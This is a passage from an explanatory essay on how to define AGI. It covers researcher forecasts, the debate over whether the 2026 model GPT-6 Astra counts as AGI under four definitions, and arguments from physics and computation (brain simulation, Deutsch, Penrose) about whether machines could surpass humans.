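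This seems right about the definition, but we still need to know why adoption is slow. If software releases have risen by only 30% because machines cannot decide what to build or tell whether a program meets its users' needs, they lack abilities that people are paid for, which counts against them under the charter. The small rise doesn't count against them if they could do these things but managers have not let them try. The number of releases would be the same either way, but an experiment could distinguish the two explanations by giving some projects entirely to AI and similar ones to human teams, then letting customers compare the products without knowing who made them.

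Another of Morris and colleagues' examples does not clearly belong on either side. They rated the picture generator DALL·E 2 as expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. They thought it might be only competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that got the best results, and some skilled users sold theirs. At least part of this difficulty counts against the system, even if one can call it a problem with the interface. A good human illustrator can work from a vague request and asks questions when it is unclear, and Morris and colleagues list knowing when to ask for help among the abilities an AGI needs.

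Slow adoption is therefore some evidence that a system can't do the work, and the evidence is stronger when there are fewer other obstacles to adoption. A hospital may wait years for a regulator to approve a system that works well. A software company that has no such regulator and is eager to cut costs has less reason to wait, so if it keeps its human staff, it may have found failures that benchmarks miss. But firms also need time to reorganise, and a model released only a few months ago has had little time to affect annual figures.

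### Two wordings, seventy years apart

The difference between what machines can do and what employers use them for also matters in forecasts. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when the same would be true of every occupation. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs in which being human is an advantage, such as jury service.

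This survey produced the even-chance dates mentioned earlier, 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. The years for a 10% chance were 2027 and 2037. To get the even-chance dates, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitted a smooth curve to them, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The estimate for tasks used answers from 1,714 people, and the estimate for occupations used answers from 774.

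In all three surveys in the series, researchers predicted that full automation of occupations would come more than sixty years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is odd because an occupation is a collection of tasks, or one complex task, so full automation should arrive at the same time or earlier. In the first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2061, but gave full automation an even chance only by about 2138, 122 years after the survey.

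Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they offer several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents were asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or predicted when automation would be adopted despite instructions to consider only when it would be feasible.

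The occupations that respondents named give some evidence against the explanation from physical work. Computing and mathematics had the most answers, with 91, followed by the sciences with 77. Health care, which does involve a lot of physical work, came third with 56, ahead of management and the arts. If respondents had been thinking mainly of physical work, plumbers and electricians would probably have ranked near the top. A future survey could test the other explanations by giving both questions the same introduction and leaving out the particular jobs for half the respondents.

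How the question was asked also changed the dates. Half of the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. For the question about tasks, they put the 50% chance 17 years away. The others gave probabilities for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues gave both groups equal weight, so 2047 is partly a compromise between the two.

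These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The same survey gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal within 22 years, but less than three years later GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics. Experts surveyed more recently have also underestimated the speed of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI's best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

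AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a 2025 forecasting exercise gave a much earlier median date for human-level AI, 2030. Their forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores were about right, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later, so this accuracy gives little reason to prefer the earlier date. The exercise asked about AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, so a machine could meet its standard without being able to wire a house and without being cheaper than a human worker. The gap between 2030 and 2047 therefore reflects different respondents and an easier question as well as two years of progress.

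## One model under four definitions: the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two executives suggested that AGI was already here, more than three years ahead of that 2030 forecast. Astra has a fairly good case for being AGI under Chollet's definition, but it almost certainly falls short on the ten-domain score. Nobody has published the evidence needed to judge it by the Legg–Hutter score or OpenAI's charter.

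### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the 3 September launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler quotes him as calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes his guess that people will one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

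Brockman had been less specific in Thompson's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), recorded before the launch. According to *OpenAI总裁*, Bu Shuqing's Chinese summary of the interview, he said that either the previous model, Astra or the next model would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

On 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he had already said so in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, and had called the milestone senseless on an August earnings call. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and has another 400,000 coming. Huang's statement can't be checked without a definition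 of AGI, though his commercial interest doesn't make it false.

Brockman's wording is harder to refute than Huang's. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) compares it to saying that the smartphone era began with the first smartphone, which lacked most of the features phones have today. If AI keeps improving, almost any recent model could pass for the start of the AGI era. Huang's claim is about the present, so it could be refuted now, given a definition of AGI.

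### How other researchers replied

Marcus (2026) replied on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He found Astra impressive and felt vindicated, since he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra writes such models down as it plays the ARC games. But nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust this ability was, and he expected Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

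Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doesn't believe Astra is AGI because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her argument is a good reason to call the claim unproved, but it is equally a reason not to assert that Astra isn't AGI.

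Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, goes further and argues that the disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, because people would have stopped disagreeing if it had. This doesn't follow, because people with different definitions can keep disagreeing about a machine however capable it becomes, as they still do about the chatbots of 2023.

Ben Goertzel told Musser that he has been using Astra and that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. The comparison with himself counts against calling Astra an ASI, but it has little bearing on whether Astra is an AGI, because a machine could match the median adult at everything without doing anything Goertzel couldn't.

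### The scores

The AGI Society, which has a conference and a journal on the subject, published a review of the two executives' claims on 10 September. The review noted that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. No test for AGI is generally accepted, it added, so it assessed Astra against the many tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. The review could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for that game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain.

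It also collected scores that OpenAI had reported:

| Test | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very difficult mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate ordinary computer software | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete professional tasks as an agent | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | Answer expert-level academic questions | 57.2% |
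| AutomationBench | Automate office workflows | 41.4% |

These percentages have no common unit, so they do not show that Astra is more than twice as good at mathematics as at office work. They also do not show how people would have done.

Some of Astra's scores are large improvements on those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 83.0% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to The Next Web (2026). On OSWorld 2.0, Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task, compared with about 40 for Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an independent assessment, Astra scored 61 on an index that combines many tests, the same as Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. If Astra's overall ability, as measured by that index, makes it AGI, then Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 are AGI too.

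Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers complain that Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimised prompts. That complaint applies less easily to its results in theoretical physics. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes the abstract of TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research problems. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The evaluation used off-the-shelf agents with no hints, and Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3. Marcus suspected that Astra would do best where answers can be verified. The result fits his guess but can't confirm it, because TheoPhysEval includes only problems with verifiable answers.

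### Four verdicts

| Definition and verdict | Evidence that counts | What it shows | What is unmeasured | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg–Hutter score: no verdict possible | Reward in a large sample of computable environments, with simple ones weighted more | Astra learns small, unfamiliar games well | Nearly all other environments, and a typical person's score | Testing Astra and a representative group of people in the same generated environments |
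| Ten-domain profile: almost certainly not AGI | Marks in all ten domains | Excellent mathematics, but little sign of lasting memory | The full profile, including sight and hearing | Full marks in every domain, including memory that lasts between sessions |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency: a good case, but no proof | Experience needed to learn new tasks, compared with people | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, with OpenAI's adapter | What Astra already knew, and skills with slow feedback or no clear goal | Equal efficiency at such skills, or a simple task that people learn quickly and Astra can't |
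| Paid work: not shown | Quality and cost of work across most occupations, compared with human workers | Part of the work in computer-based jobs, with many failures | Human results on the same tasks, and jobs that last for months | Blind comparisons with human workers in a representative sample of jobs |

The ten-domain score gives the clearest answer, even though nobody has published Astra's score in each domain. Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks in every domain, so one definite gap rules out AGI. Huxiu reports that Astra doesn't retain the compact notation it invents to solve a problem, so it can't build on that notation in the next task. Hendrycks and colleagues would not give credit for saved notes.

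A usable test for the Legg–Hutter score has existed for years. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which the AGI Society lists, generates interactive environments automatically and works for agents of any intelligence level or speed. People could take it too, though the result would still depend on the choice of reference machine.

OpenAI's charter is the natural standard for judging the words of its own president, Brockman, and *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) gives the charter's definition alongside them. Astra's weak point by this standard is reliability. If an office job required completing five tasks in a row like those in OSWorld 2.0, Astra would get all five right about 20% of the time (0.726⁵), assuming that its failures are independent and nobody corrects them. Similarly, Huxiu reports that Astra can work on its own for about 12 hours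 if a 50% chance of success is good enough, but for only 70 minutes if the required chance is 80%.

People make mistakes too, and a cheap worker who often fails can still be worth having if the failures are easy to spot. At $3 for a calculation that takes an expert up to a day, Astra is already cheaper than physicists for one part of their work. Physicists are also paid to decide which calculations are worth doing, which TheoPhysEval doesn't test.

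### Ten tasks and a wager

Marcus has a test of his own, which he agreed with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI. In December 2024 they published Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it
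- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the New York Times, without making things up
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
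- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI succeeds, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it doesn't. Ten unrelated programs wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to each task with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. A panel of judges that both men accept will decide. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

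Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. On the day Astra launched, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The September results are most relevant to the video game and proof tasks. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is encouraging for the video game task, but that task covers "almost any" video game, including many that are far larger than those in ARC-AGI-3 and full of cultural references.

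Failing this test would not show that a machine is below the level of a typical person. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two require experts, and four would stretch the most proficient people alive. A system that passed the six easier tasks would still need to pass two of the hardest four. Hardly any human could do that, so the bet is a demanding test of generality.

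### Whose result is it?

Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. These equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for decades whether they can break down. *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reports that OpenAI put thousands of agents to work on the question. According to the AGI Society's review, the proof came from an unreleased model more capable than Astra. OpenAI then used Astra to formalise the proof, which means rewriting it in a language that a program can check step by step.

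So the discovery is evidence about the unreleased model, or more exactly about thousands of agents and whatever software coordinated them. A fair human comparison might be a research institute. The formalisation is evidence about Astra. It matters for the last task in the bet, where the judges would require success on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

A company can have systems that together do everything on a list when no single system does, just as a university can employ a great chemist and a great historian without employing anyone who is both. So it matters that Brockman, as Fried reports his view, separated whether OpenAI had reached AGI from whether Astra qualified. The Navier–Stokes proof supports the claim about OpenAI much more than the claim about Astra.

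Failures also need to be attributed to the right model. Huxiu reports that an AI running a small San Francisco shop fell behind on rent, approved leave carelessly and lost $62,000 in its first four months. The article appeared a week after Astra's release, so at least most of those losses came under some earlier model. They are a reason to doubt that AI could run a business in the summer of 2026, but they are only indirect evidence about Astra.

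### Which disagreements more data could settle

A complete record of what Astra can do, how often it fails, what it costs and what it learned from would settle the argument for some of the disputants. It would show whether Walsh was wrong, and it would show Marcus how well the symbolic models hold up when the rules of a game change or the task moves into a real office. It would also show whether Astra outperforms human workers, once everybody agreed which jobs to count and what "most" means.

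Agüera y Arcas could read the same record without changing his position. "We got AGI when we started to have language", he told Musser. He argues that predicting the next word is special because doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some patients with brain damage lose it but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas says language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

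Researchers could test that last point by disabling parts of a model and seeing which abilities disappear, but they could not use the result to decide whether to call the model AGI. On Agüera y Arcas's view, Astra is certainly AGI, but so were its predecessors of several years ago, which means Huang has the date wrong. He and Marcus therefore both reject the idea that AGI arrived with Astra, for opposite reasons.

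Joscha Bach's complaint about how much text models need is also about the definition of AGI. People agree on the amount and disagree only about whether it should count against the models. Johnson's objection is about the definition too: he says the charter ignores care, responsibility and ethical judgement because it measures economic value.

Goertzel's claim that the creative spark is missing could be tested if he agreed on a test for it. Bauschard describes Demis Hassabis's proposal to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Success would be very strong evidence of originality, but failure would be harder to interpret because far less text survives from before 1910 than a modern model normally trains on.

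### When a definition changes after the test

Musser recalls that each time a program mastered something like chess or Go, researchers redrew the boundary between people and machines to keep the two apart. AI companies have been trying to remove that boundary. A change of definition can therefore be self-serving whether it preserves the boundary or removes it.

People are often right to change their minds about a test. Many once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess like a champion, until Deep Blue showed otherwise. The sensible response was to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence while keeping the same idea of what general intelligence is. A critic who rejects a test in this way should be able to name the shortcut the machine took or a related ability it lacks. A critic who can do neither and simply says the test never mattered is evading the result.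 For Astra and the ARC games, the shortcut might be training on many similar games, and the missing ability might be carrying what it learned from one task into another.

It also matters when an objection was made. ARC Prize warned about perfect scores six months before Astra's result, so repeating the warning in September did not change the standard. Marcus and Brundage amended their bet after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task on proofs. The system now only has to handle proofs that build on mathematics already in computer-checkable form. This easier task put Marcus at a disadvantage, but he accepted it before any result. Litt had separately bet that AI could not write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal, and Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he conceded that bet.

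Another useful check is to apply the new standard to people. Hardly anyone could have invented general relativity, so Hassabis's test is reasonable for the upper end of human ability. But if a sceptic made it the minimum for AGI only after machines had passed the easier tests, most people would lack general intelligence by that standard too.

The people making the claim can also evade a definition. OpenAI's charter still defined AGI when Brockman fell back on calling it a "spiritual concept", and Sam Altman has called it an "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reports. A company may reasonably drop a poor definition, but it should not then announce that AGI has arrived.

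According to Bauschard, the next ARC test will focus on invention, which Mike Knoop considers the main ability Astra has not shown. Replacing a test that machines have mastered is legitimate if ordinary people can do the new one. If the designers try hard and can no longer think of anything that people learn easily but machines don't, that would be better evidence of AGI than a perfect score on any single test.

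## The argument that no physical law stops machines from surpassing humans

A machine that met every definition of AGI would roughly match humans, but it might or might not be able to go much further. The best-known statement that nothing in nature prevents this is in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, published in the British newspaper The Independent in 2014, when the science-fiction film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that "no physical law" prevents particles from being arranged to compute in more advanced ways than a human brain does.

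Pocket calculators already outdid people at arithmetic, so the four scientists evidently meant that a machine could outdo people at thinking in general. Knowing of no law against such a machine doesn't show that it is possible, because something undiscovered may rule it out. Snyder-Beattie and Dewey (2014), in *what is superintelligence?*, gave some positive reasons two months later. They combined the idea that the brain computes with the theory that a computer can simulate any physical process, and added that there is no reason evolution would have produced the most intelligent brain possible. Their reasoning can be reconstructed as two arguments, one that machines can reach the human level and one that they can go beyond it.

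### The simulation argument

1. Human cognitive abilities result entirely from physical processes in a finite system, the brain and the body it belongs to.
2. A computer can simulate any finite physical system.
3. A good enough simulation of a brain, with suitable inputs and outputs, would perform cognitive tasks as well as the brain does.
4. The laws of physics allow a computer with enough speed and memory to run such a simulation.

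Therefore, a machine with human-level cognitive ability is physically possible.

Anyone who thinks the mind depends on a non-physical soul will reject premise 1. Some people reject premise 3 because a simulated storm doesn't get anything wet. But thinking produces information, and a simulated accountant who adds up a column of figures produces the real total. Whether the simulation would be conscious is a separate question, since none of the four definitions of general intelligence requires consciousness.

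Premise 2 extends the conclusion to computers, and it is the most disputed premise. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, for example, deny that mathematics can model a system as complex as the brain. Without premise 2, the argument still supports a weaker conclusion. Brains exist, so the laws of physics allow matter to be intelligent, and a skilled enough engineer could in principle assemble another brain. But that brain might be living tissue, which few people would call a machine.

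### The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. He and Alonzo Church conjectured that such a machine could compute everything one would naturally regard as computable. The physicist David Deutsch turned this into a claim about nature in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), where he proposed that a single universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the system. The computer must also work by finite means, which means that each step involves only a finite part of it and follows a rule that one can write down in full.

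Deutsch treats this as a physical principle mainly because physics determines what is computable. People can build calculators because the laws of nature happen to allow objects whose behaviour matches addition and multiplication. Under other laws, addition might be uncomputable, or a device might be able to tell whether any given program will ever halt, which no Turing machine can do. In our universe, engineers who add hardware to a computer soon find that more hardware doesn't let it compute any new functions, leaving aside limits on memory. Deutsch takes this as a sign that physics, and not just a lack of ingenuity, sets the limit.

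The principle doesn't hold in classical physics. In Newton's theory, a particle's position can take a continuous range of values, which a Turing machine can approximate but can't all match exactly. Quantum theory fits the principle better. Deutsch showed that the universal quantum computer he described could perfectly simulate any real system whose states are all combinations of a finite number of basic ones. Work on black holes suggests that any bounded region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states, so every finite system may be of this kind. Deutsch did not claim to have proved the principle, and wrote that the question "must remain open" until physicists understood the universe better. He gave it the same standing as the conservation of energy, which no single observation can refute, but which physicists would give up if a theory that contradicted it kept passing its tests.

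Simulating a brain would not necessarily take a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can compute every function that Deutsch's quantum computer can, though it may be much slower at some tasks. The simulation wouldn't have to be perfect either. Neurons generate electrical pulses using ion channels, protein valves that heat can open or close at random. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the brain's thinnest axons, the fibres that carry the pulses, probably fire by accident about six times a second. A brain that works reliably despite this noise can't depend on details much finer than the noise, so a simulation can leave them out. Small errors would make the simulated person's thoughts drift away from the original's, but noise would also make the thoughts of two identical brains drift apart.

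The principle does not cover speed, so premise 4 needs its own support. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many basic arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ (a million billion) would be enough. He found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

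A rough calculation gives the same range. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 pulses per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to handle each pulse, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Carlsmith also tried scaling up from artificial systems that do the work of the retina or visual cortex, and calculating the most computation the brain's energy supply could support. He found the scaling method less reliable, but thought the computer was unlikely to need more operations than the energy method allows. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could already perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, more than the top of his plausible range. Premise 4 therefore looks fairly safe, although a working system would also need enough memory and fast enough connections, which his figures don't include.

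### The improvement argument

1. A machine with human-level cognitive ability is physically possible.
2. Some of the limits on human brains come from biology and evolutionary history, and the laws of physics do not impose them on machines.
3. A machine without those limits could perform cognitive tasks better than people.

Therefore, a machine that surpasses people is physically possible.

The brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, or about 20 of a resting adult's roughly 100 watts. For most of human history, those calories were hard to get. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal. Snyder-Beattie and Dewey point out that data centres have no such constraint, and that evolution selected brains for reproductive success, which is not the same as intelligence.

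| | Human brain | Electronic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 20 watts | Hundreds of megawatts in a large data centre |
| Size | About 1.4 kg, inside a skull | Can fill a building |
| Switching | Neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second | Transistors switch billions of times a second |
| Signal speed | At most about 100 metres a second | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |

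A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres. A signal could therefore cross a machine the size of a small country in no more time than it takes to cross a human brain.

Brains are well designed in some respects, however. Scientific American quotes the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin's conclusion that axons in the cortex are "pretty close to the physical limit". If they were slightly thinner, they would have so few ion channels that accidental pulses would rise from six a second to more than 100. Doubling their width would double their energy use but add only about 40% to their speed. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have also evolved the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, which suggests that evolution has little room left to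 improve them.

This is good evidence that human brains are close to the best that neurons can do with little energy. It doesn't refute premise 2, because engineers don't have to keep using neurons, as evolution did. But it does suggest that machines will surpass brains more easily in speed and size than in energy efficiency.

Premise 3 is not guaranteed either. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow is no cleverer. Extra hardware helps only if the system is organised to use it.

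The simplest way to support premise 3 is to take the human-level machine from the simulation argument and run it faster. At 1,000 times human speed, it would do ten years' thinking in less than four days. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for a factor of 10,000. It assumes that a neuron fires 100 times a second, that a transistor switches a billion times a second, and that a machine needs 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one pulse. The machine could then do the work of a million pulses in the second a neuron takes to fire 100 times. The calculation omits the computation needed to decide whether each neuron should fire and the time needed to move data around a computer, so it shows that a large speed-up is plausible but doesn't establish how large.

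Whether a faster mind is more intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence. An employer would pay for the speed. But by Chollet's measure, a person thinking at 1,000 times normal speed is no more intelligent unless the extra thinking time lets them learn a new game in fewer moves.

Speed is also less useful when the world is slow or hard to predict. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* discusses the argument that more intelligence soon stops helping, because small errors in a forecast grow with time and looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements. He also cites research finding that weather forecasters and chess masters develop real expertise but parole officers and stockbrokers do not, partly because they get poor feedback. A machine that thought 10,000 times faster than a parole officer would still have to wait years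 to find out which prisoners reoffended. Sotala replies that the existence of limits to prediction does not mean people are anywhere near them. That is right, but how far people are from those limits probably varies a lot between subjects, and ASI requires machines to be far ahead of people in nearly all of them.

### What digital minds can do that brains can't

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind listed six advantages of digital over biological intelligence in 2026, all of which grow as computers improve:

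- **Input and output:** a language model can take in several books in seconds.
- **Processing speed:** faster or more numerous chips speed up its reasoning.
- **Memory:** it can hold far more in mind at once, and has already memorised large parts of the internet.
- **Change of hardware:** it can move to a better computer, perhaps even while running.
- **Copying:** its owner can duplicate everything, including what it has learned.
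- **Shared experience:** many copies can learn from what each of them has done.

The ability to copy skills may be machines' most important advantage over humans. Training a surgeon takes well over a decade, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning, whereas a skill learned by one machine can be copied to a thousand others the same day. So even if no single machine could be cleverer than the cleverest person, a large group of copies might outperform any human organisation. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts such groups.

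Some of these advantages have drawbacks. A thousand copies of one surgeon would all have the same blind spots. Genewein and colleagues add that a machine may not learn how to act by only replaying what another machine did. They also discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep abstractions because they communicate slowly and have to compress what they know. If he is right, a machine that can exchange everything might never need to form them. Shared experience is also of limited use to current language models, because their weights don't change as they work.

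### Penrose's uncomputable physics

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose rejects premise 2 of the simulation argument. He thinks human understanding involves a physical process that no computer can simulate. He bases this on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which the philosopher J. R. Lucas had used in 1961 to argue that the mind is not a machine.

A machine can prove theorems of arithmetic from fixed axioms by fixed rules. Gödel showed how to construct, for such a machine, a mathematical sentence that amounts to "this machine cannot prove this sentence". If the machine proved the sentence, it would have proved something false. So if the machine never proves falsehoods, it can't prove the sentence, which means the sentence is true. Lucas argued that a person can see this truth and the machine can't, so the person is not that machine. Adding the sentence to the axioms doesn't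 help, because the resulting machine has its own Gödel sentence.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out the objection that the argument works only if we know that our own reasoning is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they can't either. Lucas answers that people correct their mistakes when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. But a computer can also run a program that makes mistakes and corrects them. Paul Benacerraf added that the rules of a human mind may be so complicated that nobody could ever write down its Gödel sentence.

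Penrose has a further argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds more interesting. Suppose I know that I am a particular machine and that my reasoning is sound. I can then conclude that the system consisting of this machine plus the knowledge that I am it is sound, so the system's Gödel sentence is true. But a sound system of this kind can't prove its own Gödel sentence, so I can't be the machine. Chalmers replies that the contradiction comes from assuming that I know my own reasoning is sound, an assumption people have plenty of evidence against.

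Penrose also has to say where in the brain the uncomputable process happens. According to EPFL, a Swiss university, he proposes that microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons, hold quantum superpositions that collapse in a way no algorithm can reproduce. Tegmark, one of the four scientists who wrote in *The Independent*, calculated in 2000 that such superpositions would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds at most, far too short to influence a neuron, which takes about a millisecond to fire. Supporters of the hypothesis dispute Tegmark's assumptions, but no established theory of physics includes the uncomputable collapse that Penrose needs.

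If Penrose is right, the simulation argument fails for digital computers, but the claim about particles still holds. In Edge's *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, he says that consciousness is beyond the physics we know now but not beyond physics altogether. Brains would then use an undiscovered physical process, and engineers who discovered it could build other devices that use it. He also accepts that a computer could do a lot of what the brain does. The Navier–Stokes proof came from AI agents running on ordinary digital chips, so even very difficult research doesn't always require whatever uncomputable ingredient human mathematicians may have.

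### Deutsch's claim that people are already universal

Deutsch himself accepts that machines can match people but denies that they could surpass people in kind, as people surpass insects. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can do what any other can. It concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory, which technology can equalize.

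In *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch considered the suggestion that some concepts might need special hardware that human brains lack. He replied that any such hardware would itself be a computer, so a device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain could replace it. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults have trouble with tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could all have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, the difference is in software, meaning what people have learned and want to learn. Patel found this hard to reconcile with the similar IQ scores of identical twins who grew up apart.

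*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains a stronger objection from one contributor. Only a computer with unlimited memory is truly universal, and people don't have unlimited memory. If a theory is too big for a person's memory, the limit on quantity also limits which theories that person can understand.

Pencil and paper can extend memory, but carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. A person could work through every operation of a chess program by hand and play its winning moves without knowing why they win. At one operation per second, it would also take about 32 million years to work through the 10¹⁵ operations in one second of Carlsmith's estimate.

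Deutsch may well be right that a suitably enhanced person could grasp any idea a machine could have. This limits the improvement argument less than it seems to, because ASI is defined by comparison with people as they are now. A machine that did in an afternoon what would take them a million years would surpass them by any ordinary standard. Deutsch's prediction that people will keep up also depends on a technology for speeding up human brains, which may arrive long after the fast machines do.

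### How, when and at what cost

Neither argument shows when machines will surpass humans. If the arguments are sound now, they were equally sound in 1985, when no computer could hold a conversation. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, written before modern language models, Deutsch says that the universality of computation means AGI must be possible, but that the field had made no progress in six decades. Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, records a talk in which Deutsch called AGI inevitable but very hard, and said there was no sign that it was imminent. Recent models are a reason to doubt his pessimism about progress, but that pessimism never conflicted with his argument from physics.

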